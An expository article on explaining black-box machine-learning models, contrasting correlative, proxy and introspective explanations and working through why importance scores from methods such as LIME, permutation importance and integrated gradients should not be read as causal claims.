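# Correlative explanations of black-box models and the risk of reading them as causes

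## What an explanation of a black-box model can be about

A correlative explanation of a machine-learning model describes which inputs vary with the model's output. Analysts produce one without changing the model's design, by feeding cases to the finished model or reading its internal values and recording what varies together. The result is usually a list of scores, one per input. Someone who sees blood pressure at the top of the list will readily conclude that blood pressure causes the model's output or the outcome the model predicts. Whether either conclusion is right depends on how the analyst computed the score and on how the inputs relate to one another and to the outcome.

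Here, a *model* is a function f that takes the values of several variables, called *inputs* or features, and returns a prediction. For example, the inputs might be a patient's age, heart rate and laboratory results, and the output the probability of death. A training algorithm starts from past cases with recorded inputs x and true outcomes y. It searches a large family of functions for the f that minimises the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where n is the number of cases and L measures how far a prediction is from the outcome, for instance by their squared difference. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, treats this method, empirical risk minimisation, as the theoretical basis of modern machine learning, and reports the common criticism that it ignores how the inputs depend on one another. The algorithm can use any input that lowers the loss,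 regardless of why it does so.

A model is a *black box* when people can observe its outputs but cannot follow how it produces them, either because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex. Logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, is easy to inspect. Neural networks are not, but people use them because they are often more accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived.

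The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients, even though they were more accurate than a system that learned readable rules. That system had learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and the researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix that fault, but they worried about others they could not detect, perhaps a similar pattern for pregnant women.

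People want explanations for reasons besides finding faults. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, draws on earlier work to list several: developers want to verify and improve a model, users want to know whether to trust it, people affected by a decision want to know whether it was fair, organisations that deploy models want to comply with the law and have people accept their models, and regulators want trustworthy models and someone accountable for them. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, point out that the European Union's AI Act contains a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of individual decisions in high-risk settings. They also mention scientists, who mostly use a model as a means of learning about something else. For example, a biologist whose model predicts a disease well may hope to learn from it what drives the disease.

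The developer wants to change the model, the rejected loan applicant wants a different decision, and the biologist eventually wants to change the course of the disease. Yao ties the demand for explanations to the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or the probabilities of its values. On that account, all three are asking for causes of different effects.

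### Observing a value and setting it

Two variables *correlate* when they tend to move together. The usual measure, the correlation coefficient, runs from −1 to 1. It is the average, across cases, of the product of the two variables' distances from their means, each measured in standard deviations. A coefficient of 1 means that the cases lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line tendency. The coefficient can miss curved relationships. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example y = x², where x follows a bell curve centered on 0. There, x completely determines y, yet their correlation is 0. Association is a broader notion, present whenever knowing x changes the probabilities of y.

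A household barometer's reading is associated with rain but has no effect on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that air pressure is low on 30 per cent of days, that it rains on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of other days, and that the needle always matches the pressure. Someone who sees the needle at "low" should expect rain with probability 0.8. If the owner pins the needle at "low" for a year, it will still rain on 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31 per cent of days, the same as if the needle had been left alone.

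Air pressure is a *confounder*, a variable that makes two others correlate by influencing both, though neither affects the other. Pinning the needle is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable's value from outside instead of observing it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two operations. The probability of rain when the needle is observed to be low is P(rain | needle low) = 0.8, while the probability when the needle is set low is P(rain | do(needle low)) = 0.31. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable being set. Randomised trials rest on the same idea, since assigning a drug by lot stops the patient's sex, age and everything else that would ordinarily decide who takes it from doing so.

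A log of barometer readings and rainfall cannot show whether low readings cause rain, because the log would look the same either way.

### Three statements that one score may be taken to make

Suppose an analyst reports a large negative score for asthma in a model of pneumonia deaths. A reader could interpret the score in at least three ways. Raskutti and colleagues define kinds of relevance like these by what would have to be true for the input to have no importance, and their definitions make the differences exact.

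| Statement | What "no importance" would mean |
|---|---|
| Association: the input goes together with the outcome in the data | P(y \| xⱼ) is the same for every value of the input xⱼ |
| Claim about the model: the output would change if the model received a different value of the input | f(x) equals some function of the other inputs alone |
| Claim about the world: the real outcome would change if someone changed the real quantity | P(y \| do(xⱼ)) is the same for every value of xⱼ |

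The association was real in the pneumonia records, where patients with a history of asthma died less often than other patients. The claim about the model was also true, at least for the project's logistic regression, which had a negative weight on asthma. Changing the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and nothing else in the record lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues observe that the researchers could easily correct that weight by making it positive or zero. At zero, the model's output would no longer depend on asthma, but the association would be as strong as before because the records would be unchanged.

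The claim about the world is more problematic. Caruana and colleagues attribute the pattern to hospitals usually sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their risk fell below that of pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, asthmatics would have been at much higher risk, but that conclusion has to come from medical knowledge because the model's data concerned patients in hospital. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) describes the problem as a change of question. The researchers had trained the model to predict a patient's chance of survival with the usual inpatient care, and they wanted to use it to judge the chance of survival if the patient was sent home. They had stated their assumption that the two chances would be similar for low-risk patients, but for asthmatics they were far apart.

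The asthma score may have been more than a correlation. If the explanation from intensive care is correct, giving somebody asthma while hospitals carried on as usual might have lowered that person's risk, because of the extra care. Giving somebody asthma and withholding the extra care would have raised it. A claim about the world has to specify what is changed and what stays the same, which the asthma score did not do.

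Other hospital data show confounding more clearly. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of what researchers can learn about daily rhythms from patient records, reports that the hour at which a clinician orders a laboratory test predicts death, in some cases better than the test's result. Staff collect routine samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round. A test at an unusual hour often means that a patient's condition has become worrying. The patient's condition influences both the hour of the test and the chance of death. A model that receives the hour may well depend on it, and the review gives good reason to expect the same association in new data from similar hospitals. However, moving every test to six in the morning would not prevent any deaths, because it would not change the patients' condition.

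An importance score can also miss a real cause. Flaxman and colleagues built small artificial systems in which they knew every causal link, then compared a standard importance score with the true effect of an intervention. In one system, X1 influences X2, and X2 influences the outcome. When a model receives both, X1 gets a low score because X2 already carries all the information X1 provides about the outcome, yet manipulating X1 would change the outcome a great deal. Similarly, if salt raised the risk of stroke only by raising blood pressure, a model with a good blood-pressure reading could predict that risk without using salt intake. In another system, the outcome produces the input, as influenza produces a fever. That input got a high score even though its true effect on the outcome was zero.

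How hard a statement is to check also depends on whether it is about the model or about the world. Watson imagines a patient, Jack, whom a highly accurate model diagnoses with a rare disease although he shows no outward symptoms. If Jack wants to know what in his record led the model to its output, an analyst can find out by changing one input at a time and running the model again, provided that the model does not retrain while in use, involves no randomness and allows unlimited queries. There is no hidden confounder, and the analyst can observe directly what the model would have output otherwise. Suppose the diagnosis disappears when the analyst enters a lower heart rate. This finding about the model may be of little use if Jack wants to know what in his body accounts for the disease, because his heart rate may only be a stand-in for some mechanism that nobody measured.

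Watson suggests that people decide which of the two they are asking about before they choose a method. This seems right, but it does not help anyone who wants to know about the body and has only the model to go on. *Feature salience* (2026) states that fitted models, and the scores analysts compute from them, cannot in general be used to distinguish an input that causes the outcome from one that the outcome causes, or from one that shares a hidden cause with it. A score can support a causal claim if the input was randomly assigned, or under other, more demanding conditions. Authors do not always meet these conditions before making such claims. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such scores, notes that some published applied papers say one input matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon", which the usual methods cannot support without strong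 assumptions about how the data arose.

### Two correlated inputs and two models

Strong correlation between inputs, which statisticians call multicollinearity, makes all this worse because quite different functions can then fit the same records. Raskutti and colleagues describe the limiting case, where x2 is an exact copy of x1. The function ½·x1 + ½·x2 depends on both inputs, but it returns the same value as x1 alone in every case that can occur. Which function an analyst ends up with may depend on the fitting method. When the data cannot separate the effects of two inputs, lasso regression gives all the importance to one of them and ridge regression divides it equally, according to *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) notes more generally that in biology research, a wide variety of models may represent the natural process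 equally well.

A small artificial example, less extreme than the exact copy, has the advantage that the truth is known. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that a value of 1 lies one standard deviation above average. Their correlation is 0.9. A common cause outside the data produces it, and neither input influences the other. The outcome is

y = 2·x1 + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with either input. The equation describes how the world produces y: raise x1 by one unit from outside, and y rises by 2 on average; set x2 to anything at all, and y stays as it was. Two candidate models are on offer:

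f_a = 2·x1

f_b = x1 + x2

In a fairly typical case, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.9, f_a returns 2 and f_b returns 1.9. The noise in y can easily hide a difference of that size. The three statements still come out differently for the two inputs and the two models.

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with y in the data | yes | yes |
| Output of f_a depends on it | yes, 2 per unit | no |
| Output of f_b depends on it | yes, 1 per unit | yes, 1 per unit |
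| Setting the real quantity changes y | yes, 2 per unit | no |

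## Proxy, introspective and correlative explanations

Suppose an analyst receives f_b = x1 + x2 as a black box and can run it on inputs but cannot see the formula. There are roughly three ways to explain it. The analyst can fit a simpler model to its outputs and study that, which gives a proxy explanation. The developers can build a new version that gives reasons along with its predictions, which gives an introspective explanation. Or the analyst can record how the original model's output varies with its inputs, which gives a correlative explanation. These names are working labels, and other authors sometimes use them for different things, so a reader often has to find out how an explanation was produced before deciding what it supports.

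### Proxy explanations

To make a proxy, an analyst trains a second model, g, to predict the black box's outputs, rather than the true outcomes, for a set of cases. The analyst chooses g from a class of models that people can read. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised classes. A decision tree puts each case through a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds some value, to reach a prediction. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule, so the explanation of a refused loan might be "income below 30,000 and more than two missed payments".

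The usual measure of a proxy is its *fidelity*, which Guidotti and colleagues define as how accurately it imitates the black box. If the outputs are classes, fidelity can be the share of cases in which g(x) = f(x). If they are numbers, a common choice is

R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the black box's average output. R² is 1 when the proxy reproduces every output and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average. Neither measure involves the truth, so a proxy can imitate a bad model perfectly.

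A proxy can also have high fidelity and use the wrong inputs. Suppose the analyst keeps the explanation of f_b short by allowing the proxy only one input. The best linear choice with x1 is g = 1.9·x1, because x2 is on average 0.9·x1 in the records. The outputs of f_b have variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. The proxy misses only the part of x2 that x1 does not predict, which has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so its fidelity is 1 − 0.19/3.8 = 0.95. But g = 1.9·x2 has the same fidelity, and a reader will conclude from it that only x2 matters. Even for f_a = 2·x1, which ignores x2, the proxy 1.8·x2 has a fidelity of 0.81.

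These figures hold only for records in which the two inputs move together. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, f_b returns 0 and the proxy 1.9·x1 returns 1.9. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, compare the problem to drawing a curve through data points. Many explanations fit any finite set of decisions, and in general the only way to find out whether one of them matches the black box on a given input is to test it on that input.

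Large models are hard to imitate. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters that performs about ten billion arithmetic operations on a single picture. According to *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023), a proxy for a large model with sufficiently complex behaviour will either be a poor approximation or be too big to interpret easily. Gilpin and colleagues report that DeepRED, a method that turns neural networks into decision trees, produces trees that match the network closely but can be quite large, and that producing them takes a lot of time and memory.

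DeepRED extracts rules from a network layer by layer, whereas other methods use only inputs and outputs. A proxy that draws on a network's internals is still a proxy, because the reader ends up studying a second model. Anyone can run this second model on new cases, measure its fidelity and count its rules or weights. Gilpin and colleagues consider proxy methods attractive because researchers can compare them by how much fidelity they achieve at a given complexity.

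Some critics reject proxies in principle, arguing that a proxy works in a completely different way from the black box and so rationalises the decision without genuinely explaining it. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* calls this the "rationalization objection" and draws on the philosophy of science to reply that people do gain understanding from idealised models that are false in detail. For example, a physicist may ignore air resistance when calculating how a hammer falls. But the physicist knows that the same calculation would fail for a feather, while someone who uses 1.9·x1 in place of f_b may not know that it fails when x2 is −1. The reply seems convincing to me only where somebody has checked the limits of the proxy.

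### How LIME builds a proxy for one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. It imitates the black box only in the neighbourhood of one case, x, where a simple model has a better chance of fitting. It works as follows:

1. Create many variations z of the case. In a table, this means drawing new values for the inputs. In a photograph it means blanking out patches, and in a text deleting words.
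2. Run the black box on each variation and record its output f(z).
3. Give each variation a weight that falls with its distance from x, for instance w(z) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model g that minimises Σ w(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² plus a penalty for complexity.
5. Report the coefficients of g as the scores of the inputs.

*Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) fits LIME's linear model with lasso regression, whose penalty pushes small coefficients to zero and so keeps the explanation short. It notes that LIME's scores come from this linear model, while the other methods it compares derive theirs from the original network.

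The choice of σ can decide the result. For example, a bank's model might return 1 (approve) for incomes of 40,000 or more and 0 (refuse) below that, for an applicant who earns 50,000. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses just five variations, with incomes of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand, and omits the penalty. The outputs are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If σ is 20 thousand, the incomes of 30 and 70 thousand each get a weight of 0.37 and the fitted line rises by 0.016 per thousand, so income has a positive score. If σ is 5 thousand, the one refused variation has almost no weight and the slope is less than a millionth, so income appears irrelevant.

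Both results are calculated correctly. A small change in this applicant's income would not change the decision, but a large drop would. A customer who sees only the score cannot tell whether it reflects the small change or the large drop.

### Introspective explanations

Developers usually have to plan for an introspective explanation before they train the model. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) describes several ways of doing so: they can build the model from functions that are easy to interpret, make some of its components more transparent, or train an explainer together with it. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, add that such a network can be optimised for its predictions and its explanations at once. In the simplest version, training minimises

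L_prediction + λ·L_explanation,

where L_explanation penalises bad explanations and λ sets how much they count. The finished model returns a prediction with something attached to it, perhaps a rule, a set of highlighted words or a sentence.

Sheh and Monteath call an explanation *introspective* only if it comes from the process that produced the decision and keeps some meaning a person can follow. Without the requirement of meaning, every computer program would qualify, because a programmer can always print the contents of its memory at each step, which would give a complete account of the decision that nobody could use. A small decision tree is the ideal case, because the path a patient's record takes through the tree both determines the prediction and serves as the explanation.

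Neural networks that developers train to explain themselves do not reach this ideal. One part of the network may produce the prediction while another produces the explanation. Sheh and Monteath point out that the two may share intermediate steps, but nothing guarantees that the same operation produces both. A similar problem arises with attention weights, which many networks compute to control how much information from each word or image region reaches later layers. Gilpin and colleagues accept a map of these weights as a form of explanation, even though developers do not train the weights for that purpose. The map shows what information reached the later layers, but not what those layers did with it.

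Explanations written in ordinary sentences may also misdescribe how the model reached its output. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that most research on them aims to improve the model's predictions, on the idea that a model forced to reason about its behaviour will generalise better. An explanation could improve predictions in this way even if it were inaccurate.

A rejected loan applicant cannot retrain the bank's model, and an outside auditor usually cannot either. If the bank replaces its model with one that gives reasons for its decisions, those reasons do not explain why the old model rejected an application last year.

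More recently, researchers have begun to use *introspective* for language models that they train to describe themselves. Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, imagines a language model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. A doctor can already ask it why and get a fluent answer, but many studies have found that such answers may not reflect how the model arrived at its decision. Li wants to train models so that the answers do, and proposes a definition with three parts:

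- *Self-consistency.* The description has to match the model's behaviour or its internal workings. If the diagnosis tends to follow whatever illness the doctor suggests, the description should mention the suggestion.
- *Causality.* A change in one should produce a change in the other. If developers train the model to stop following suggestions, its description should change accordingly.
- *Privileged access.* The model has to describe itself better than a different model could after the same amount of training, with the same computing resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

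Privileged access is required because a model might learn to predict its own behaviour just as an outsider would, from patterns in that behaviour. Li reports early experiments in which models had an advantage in explaining their own computations, especially with little training data. However, Li advocates the approach and describes it as an early research agenda that needs more validation.

Training a model to describe itself also changes the model, so descriptions that were correct at the start may be wrong by the end. Many test questions are too easy. Anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" when a model completes "Paris is the capital of", so a right answer is no evidence of introspection. Some of the training descriptions come from other interpretability methods, and if a method credits the wrong input, the model may learn to give the same wrong answer about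 itself.

### Correlative explanations

Gilpin and colleagues describe a correlative method for images, in which an analyst covers part of a picture, reruns the network, and repeats this for other parts. The resulting map shows where covering the picture affected the output. An analyst who can inspect the network's parameters can get a map faster by computing the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Both methods produce an attribution for each input.

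An attribution does not show how the model uses the input. Sheh and Monteath distinguish *attribute identity* explanations, which list the inputs that mattered, from *attribute use* explanations, which include where the model's decisions change. A high score for income is an attribute identity explanation, so an applicant cannot learn from it that the bank's threshold is 40,000.

AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, describe a network that correctly recognises a spoonbill, a pink wading bird with a flat bill. For the question "Why spoonbill?", an explanation method produces a map highlighting the bird's head and body. But flamingos have the same colour and body shape. An ornithologist who wants to know why the network did not predict "flamingo" would look for a different feature, the flamingo's S-shaped neck. AlRegib and Prabhushankar call such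 maps "observed correlation" explanations, because "why" is a causal question and the maps show correlated features. This is the closest term I know of to *correlative* as used here.

Correlations can mislead people about the model as well as about birds. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that methods without access to a model's internals may pick up correlations between inputs and predictions that do not reflect how the model works. In the records from the running example, the output of f_a has a correlation of 0.9 with x2, an input that f_a never uses. If the analyst changes x2 while holding x1 fixed, the output stays the same. Neither procedure alters the model, but the first gives x2 a score of 0.9 and the second gives it a score of 0.

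### How the labels compare with established ones

The most common division in the literature is between *intrinsic* (or ante hoc) methods, which make the model explainable by design, and *post-hoc* methods, which explain a model that was not designed to be explainable. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) starts with this distinction. It then separates global explanations of a whole model from local explanations of single decisions, and methods that work on any model from methods that work only on a specific type.

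Post-hoc methods include both proxies and correlative explanations. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) lists five post-hoc mechanisms: computing gradients, perturbing the inputs, fitting an interpretable model, passing importance scores backwards through the network, and searching for an altered input that keeps only what the classification needs. Of these, only fitting an interpretable model creates a proxy.

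Guidotti and colleagues sort methods by the problem they solve. *Model explanation* means finding a readable model that imitates the whole black box. *Outcome explanation* means giving the reasons for one decision. *Model inspection* means showing a property of the black box, such as how its output responds to an input. *Transparent design* means building a readable model from the start. Ras and colleagues use three categories that are close to the ones here: model distillation, intrinsic methods and visualisation.

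| | Intrinsic or post-hoc | Ras and colleagues | Guidotti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | post-hoc | model distillation | model explanation, or outcome explanation if local |
| Introspective | usually intrinsic | intrinsic methods | transparent design |
| Correlative | post-hoc | visualisation | model inspection, or outcome explanation for one case |

Outcome explanation appears in two rows because a local linear model and a heat map can both be offered as reasons for a single decision.

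Separating proxy, introspective and correlative explanations is useful because they go wrong in different ways. Readers of a proxy explanation should check how well the proxy matches the black box, and on which cases. For an introspective explanation, they should check whether the part of the model that produced the explanation also took part in the decision. For a correlative explanation, they should check how the analyst varied the inputs and what else varied with them.

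How much it matters that an explanation gives the true reason depends on its use. Sheh and Monteath think a plausible, easily understood explanation may best serve an owner wondering about a service robot's odd behaviour, whereas an accident investigator needs the true reason. They also warn that users may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have been given.

### Cases that do not fit neatly

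LIME is built as a proxy, and *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?* (2019) calls it the best-known one. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) also counts SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs, as a proxy. But Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, discusses both methods under the heading of correlation, because their scores indicate which features are relevant to an output but not whether those features play a causal role. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses "proxy" both for helper models that imitate a black box fully and for those that only approximate the importance of its inputs, and says the two are often hard to tell apart.

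I do not think these authors really disagree about LIME. "Proxy" describes how LIME produces its scores, and "correlation" describes the kind of claim Hildt thinks those scores can support. A LIME score can therefore be wrong because the linear model fits badly, and even when the fit is good, it can mislead readers who take a correlation for a cause.

One of Hildt's examples shows how hard it can be to tell these problems apart. Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to sort brain scans into four classes, from no dementia to moderate dementia. Each network classified more than 82 per cent of the test scans correctly, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. Hildt finds this counterintuitive from a medical point of view, and notes that nobody knows whether the networks or LIME caused the differences. The networks may have relied on different regions, just as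 f_a and f_b use different inputs to reach similar outputs. A simple check would be to run LIME several times on the same network and scan, using new variations of the scan each time. If the highlighted regions changed, LIME would be responsible for at least some of the disagreement. Even if they stayed the same, they might have nothing to do with the disease.

Gradient methods are hard to classify for a different reason, since they need access to a network's internals but do not alter the network. Sheh and Monteath treat some explanations from input gradients as partly introspective, and *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (2019) counts saliency maps, the heat maps that gradients often produce, as "introspections". I would call these explanations correlative, because someone without access to the internals can estimate the same gradient by changing each input slightly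 and running the model again. For f_b, both methods give 1 for x1 and 1 for x2. Internal access makes the calculation faster but does not make the result a reason supplied by the model.

Some explanations fit none of the three families. *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* describes systems in which a second network writes a sentence to justify the first network's action, for instance that a car is accelerating because its lane is clear. The second network is not a proxy in the usual sense, because it need not imitate the first one's decisions. The sentence is not introspective, because the first network did not supply it, and it is not correlative, because it does not report how that network's output varies with its inputs. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses the word *justification* for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe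 the process that led to it. A clear lane is a good reason to accelerate even if the driving network was responding to something else.

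## How correlative methods compute their scores

A correlative score depends on how the analyst varies the inputs and summarises the change in the output. The main methods differ in both respects, so they often give different numbers for the same model, even when its inputs are uncorrelated.

Take an invented model that predicts how much more or less a field will yield than the average field that season, in tonnes per hectare. The input x1 is 1 if the farmer used a lot of fertiliser and −1 if the farmer used little. The input x2 is 1 in a wet season and −1 in a dry one. The model is

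f = x1 + x1·x2

The term x1·x2 is an *interaction*, so the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. The formula reduces to 2·x1 in a wet season and to 0 in a dry season, so fertiliser makes a difference only in wet seasons. The records contain one field for each combination, and every prediction is exactly right.

| Field | Fertiliser, x1 | Rain, x2 | Prediction and true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
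| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0 |

### Permutation importance

*Permutation importance* is the rise in a model's error when one input stops carrying information about the case. To measure it, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Run the model on a set of records and compute its average error.
2. Shuffle the values of one input among the records, leaving the other inputs and the true outcomes in place.
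3. Run the model again and compute the new error.
4. Report how much the error rose.

Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a version for any model by comparing two quantities:

e_orig = E[L(f(x1, x2), y)]

e_switch = E[L(f(x1′, x2), y)]

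Here E is the average over cases, L is the loss, and x1′ is the value of x1 from another case picked at random. The reported score is the ratio e_switch / e_orig. A ratio of 1 means scrambling the input leaves the error unchanged, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the error. The ratio can fall below 1 if, for example, the model's predictions rise with an input while the outcome falls. An analyst can also report the difference, e_switch − e_orig, which is the only option for the farm model because its original error of 0 makes the ratio undefined.

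The result of a single shuffle depends on which values happen to be swapped. If the shuffle swaps the fertiliser values of fields A and B, nothing changes, because both are 1. If it swaps A with C and B with D, the predictions for A and C are each wrong by 4, and the average squared error is 8. One remedy is to repeat the shuffle. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), which trains models on the results of group cooperation experiments, repeats it 30 times for each input, on records that the models did not see in training.

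Fisher and colleagues avoid relying on one random shuffle by combining each case with the input's value from every other case. Four fields give twelve combinations. Switching fertiliser produces a squared error of 16 in four of the twelve and zero in the rest, so the average squared error rises by 64/12 = 5.33. Switching rain produces a squared error of 4 in eight combinations, so the average rises by 32/12 = 2.67.

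These scores are in squared tonnes per hectare. The public-goods study uses the root mean squared error, which has the same unit as the outcome. On that scale, fertiliser scores 2.31 and rain scores 1.63. Fertiliser is then 1.4 times as important as rain instead of twice as important, though the model and the records are the same.

Permutation importance describes a whole model over a set of records. To compute it, the analyst needs only the true outcomes and the ability to run the model. Another common procedure is to retrain the model without an input and compare the errors. Fisher and colleagues point out that this comparison involves two models, so it does not measure how much either of them relies on the input. If x2 were an exact copy of x1, a model retrained without x1 could do as well as the original, even if the original used x1 and ignored x2.

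### Partial dependence and its case-by-case version

*Partial dependence*, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the model's average prediction when the analyst fixes one input at a chosen value. The analyst enters that value in every record, leaves the other inputs as they are, runs the model and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. For input x1 in a set of n records, its height at the value a is

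PD(a) = (1/n) Σ f(a, x2ᵢ).

With fertiliser set to 1 in all four fields, the model returns 2, 0, 2 and 0, which average 1. With fertiliser set to −1, the average is −1, so the curve for fertiliser rises by 2. In a wet season the model returns 2, 2, −2 and −2, and in a dry season it returns 0 for every field. Both average 0, so the curve for rain is flat, although rain's permutation importance was 2.67.

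In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) produced the same effect with a fitted model. They simulated 1,000 records in which the outcome rises by 5 for each unit of X2 when a third input is zero or more, and falls by 5 when that input is negative. The partial dependence curve for X2 suggested no meaningful relationship.

They proposed drawing a separate curve for each record, called an *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve. In the farm example, a change from dry to wet raises the prediction from 0 to 2 for A and B and lowers it from 0 to −2 for C and D. The partial dependence curve is the average of these four curves.

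Goldstein and colleagues also applied the method to a random forest that predicts house prices in districts of Boston. On average, the predicted price hardly changed with the age of the homes, though it perhaps fell slightly. In the individual curves, it seemed to rise with age in districts where homes had more rooms and fall where they had fewer.

An ICE curve describes how the model treats one case, while a partial dependence curve describes the whole model. Both are in the unit of the model's output, and neither requires the true outcomes. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists partial dependence and permutation importance among the most popular methods for whole models, along with accumulated local effects, a method related to partial dependence that adds up small local changes.

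### Occlusion

Covering parts of a picture, as described earlier, is a form of *occlusion*. To explain a single prediction this way, an analyst replaces one input with a fixed value and records how far the output drops:

score of input i = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ),

where bᵢ is the replacement. Zeiler and Fergus used the method in 2014 on image classifiers. The analyst needs only to run the model, once for the original case and once for each input or patch, and the score has the unit of the output.

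Suppose the analyst explains the prediction for field A by replacing each input in turn with 0, halfway between the two recorded values. Replacing fertiliser lowers the prediction from 2 to f(0, 1) = 0, so fertiliser scores 2. Replacing rain lowers it from 2 to f(1, 0) = 1, so rain scores 1. The scores add up to 3, more than the prediction of 2, because replacing either input also removes the interaction, which therefore counts twice.

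Occlusion gives fertiliser a score of 0 for field B, where the season is dry. This agrees with the formula, in which fertiliser does not affect the prediction in a dry season.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient describes how a model's output responds to very small changes in the input for one case. In *Explainable AI techniques [2/3]*, written for the French data protection authority, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) give the example of a network that scores how likely a picture is to show the digit 0. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so the gradient has 784 numbers, one per pixel. Berkouk and colleagues call such explanations correlative.

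For the farm model, the gradient is 1 + x2 for fertiliser and x1 for rain, which gives 2 and 1 at field A. These scores are in tonnes per hectare per unit of input, so rescaling an input changes its score. Many analysts multiply each gradient by the input's value, as they would multiply coefficient by input in a linear model, which puts the score in the unit of the output. The gradient method needs a model with a usable slope, and computing the gradient exactly and quickly requires access to the model's internals. A decision tree has no usable slope because its output changes in steps.

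The gradient can be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output is 1 there and would be 0 at x = 0. The bank's loan model had the same property, since a small change in income did not change the decision.

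Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a comparison case x′, called the baseline. The analyst moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual case, computes the gradient at many points on the way, and multiplies its average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α is the fraction of the way covered. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. Its average is ½, the distance is 2, and the score is 1. The scores of all inputs always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations suffice in practice.

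For field A and a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs equal α along the path. The gradient for fertiliser is 1 + α, which averages 1.5, and the gradient for rain is α, which averages 0.5. The averages add up to 2, the whole prediction, so the interaction is no longer counted twice.

The baseline can change the result completely. If the analyst compares field A with field B, which had the same amount of fertiliser but a dry season, fertiliser gets 0 and rain gets 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives a similar example with f = x1·x2 and argues that both results are valid because they answer questions about different comparisons. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as a neutral baseline.

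They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It offers four new sets of properties that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. None of these results determines which baseline an analyst should choose.

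### Shapley values

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divide a group's earnings among its members when some of them achieve more together than apart. In an explanation, the members are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction.

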